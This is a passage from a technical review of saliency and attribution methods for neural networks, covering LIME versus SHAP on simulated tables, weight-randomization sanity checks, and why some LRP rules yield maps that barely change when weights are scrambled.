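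This study at least uses trained models, but real photographs have no clear list of parts to remove, and few tables have only three columns. The time-series result is a good reason to check KernelSHAP's settings on long inputs, but weak evidence that Shapley values don't suit such data.

### LIME and SHAP on simulated tables

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* compares LIME and SHAP on simulated tables whose outcomes follow a known formula. The researchers trained the tabular network TabResNet on three kinds of data and repeated each test with ten random seeds. The next table shows results, with 95% confidence intervals, for smooth non-linear effects and for effects that change in steps. "Slope error" is the squared difference between each method's scores and the network's local slopes.

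| Data and measure | LIME | SHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.62 ± 0.08 | 0.56 ± 0.06 |
| Smooth, slope error (lower is better) | 0.43 ± 0.09 | 1.61 ± 0.35 | 6.00 ± 0.24 |
| Stepped, faithfulness | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 0.65 ± 0.03 |
| Stepped, slope error | 3.20 ± 0.70 | 4.38 ± 0.86 | 8.81 ± 0.72 |
| Stepped, correlation with Shapley values | 0.82 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |

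The faithfulness intervals for LIME and SHAP overlap on all three kinds of data, including the linear data, where both scored 0.79. On the smooth data, LIME's interval also overlaps with the interval for random scores, so this measure could easily miss a real difference between LIME and SHAP. Random scores did best on two of the three kinds of data under another measure, monotonicity after retraining.

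LIME's lower slope error is unsurprising, since its coefficients come from a local linear fit. Its advantage in matching Shapley values on stepped data is much more surprising, because SHAP is designed to estimate those values. A small sample might explain this, or SHAP and the reference values might use different ways of removing columns. The paper doesn't give the compute budgets or name the SHAP estimator, so its results can't show whether the method that needed more computation was better.

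The comparison uses a trained network, so it is more relevant to practice than one on hand-built models. For real tables, the safest conclusion is that neither method consistently ranks columns better than the other.

### Scrambling the network's weights

A simpler check works on any trained network, even when the right explanation isn't known. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random ones and recomputed the heatmap. A map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. They randomized the last layer first and worked back towards the input, and in a separate test randomized one layer at a time.

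They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for a properly trained one, the map can't explain how images relate to labels.

Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no model, can produce pictures much like these maps.

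Grad-CAM passed, but its result on the image network Inception v3 was less clear. After the network's weights were scrambled, Grad-CAM's maps were about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's were, measured by SSIM, a score of visual similarity. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, which may make them look alike even when they highlight different regions.

A bird remained visible in the gradient × input map after the researchers scrambled many of the model's layers, because the method multiplies the gradients by the picture. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers changed. Basic LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input in a ReLU network, so a recognisable object in its heatmap isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

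*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that Deep SHAP's maps change when the network's weights change. LIME and KernelSHAP depend only on the network's outputs, so their explanations can stay the same only if the predictions do.

### Why some LRP maps barely change

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the check on several LRP rules with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions, gave almost the same map even after they scrambled convolutional layers. The common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 had the same problem. On the intact VGG-16, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 also gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

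A small example shows the cause. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second. The other sends 40% and 60%. Starting with all the relevance on one neuron or the other gives these shares for the first neuron further down:

| Layers passed | Start at neuron 1 | Start at neuron 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
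| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 | 0.002 |

After five layers, the result barely depends on the starting point, which in a real network is the class. Negative shares can prevent this. If the first neuron sent 150% and −50% instead, the difference would grow by a factor of 1.1 at each layer.

The basic rule keeps negative contributions and doesn't have this problem. Sixt and colleagues found that using it only in the final fully connected layers, with the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, only partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, scrambling made regions of the map brighter or darker but didn't change the details within them, and on ResNet-50 the maps still converged. They didn't test the γ rule, but it approaches the first αβ setting as γ grows, so a large γ is likely to cause a similar problem.

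*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) gives another reason why these maps look convincing. A ReLU neuron is active only when its weights point broadly in the same direction as its input. Adding up the weights of many active neurons therefore roughly recreates the input, even if the weights are random. Zheng, Sang and Xu proved this for a network with one hidden layer and many filters. Rules that discard negative contributions can thus produce a clear outline of a cat from an untrained network.

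LRP showed a related fault in a test with a known answer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) arranges several images in a grid and connects each class output to only one cell, so the other cells can't affect that output. When the researchers added a layer that left every output unchanged, LRP with the rule that ignores negative contributions put nearly all the relevance on the disconnected cells.

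As a simplified example, suppose one network computes a score of 2 from the connected cell, and an equivalent network computes 2 + 98 − 98, where both 98s come from the other cells. A rule that leaves out the −98 gives those cells 98% of the relevance. The basic rule keeps both terms, and they cancel.

### How to run the check

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should change when a model does, but object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change. Several of these researchers helped invent LRP. They proved that random noise gets very low SSIM (structural similarity) scores, which gives noisy gradient maps an advantage in such rankings that is unrelated to faithfulness.

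They also argue that a correct map should keep some of its structure when the last layers are scrambled, because the earlier layers stay intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, and strong activations in them tend to remain influential. In a ResNet-34, shortcut connections carry information around the scrambled layer, and the class scores before and after scrambling one layer were clearly correlated. It was therefore reasonable that the LRP map hardly changed.

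In a test on 1,000 photographs, Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants beat plain gradients and gradient × input by a wide margin. This result has the usual weaknesses of removal tests. It also doesn't show that the maps distinguish between classes, because a map that outlines the only object in a photograph can do well whichever class it is meant to explain.

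The result of the check also depends on the images. In an ordinary photograph with one object, a trained and a random network may both produce a map of that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with networks trained to recognise one or the other. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so guided backpropagation passed the check.

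Binder and colleagues recommend using the check only as a pass-or-fail test and keeping the signs of the scores. Their objections are weaker against comparing the cat and spaniel maps, because that comparison doesn't scramble anything. It needs only two explanations of the same image, preferably an image that contains both objects.
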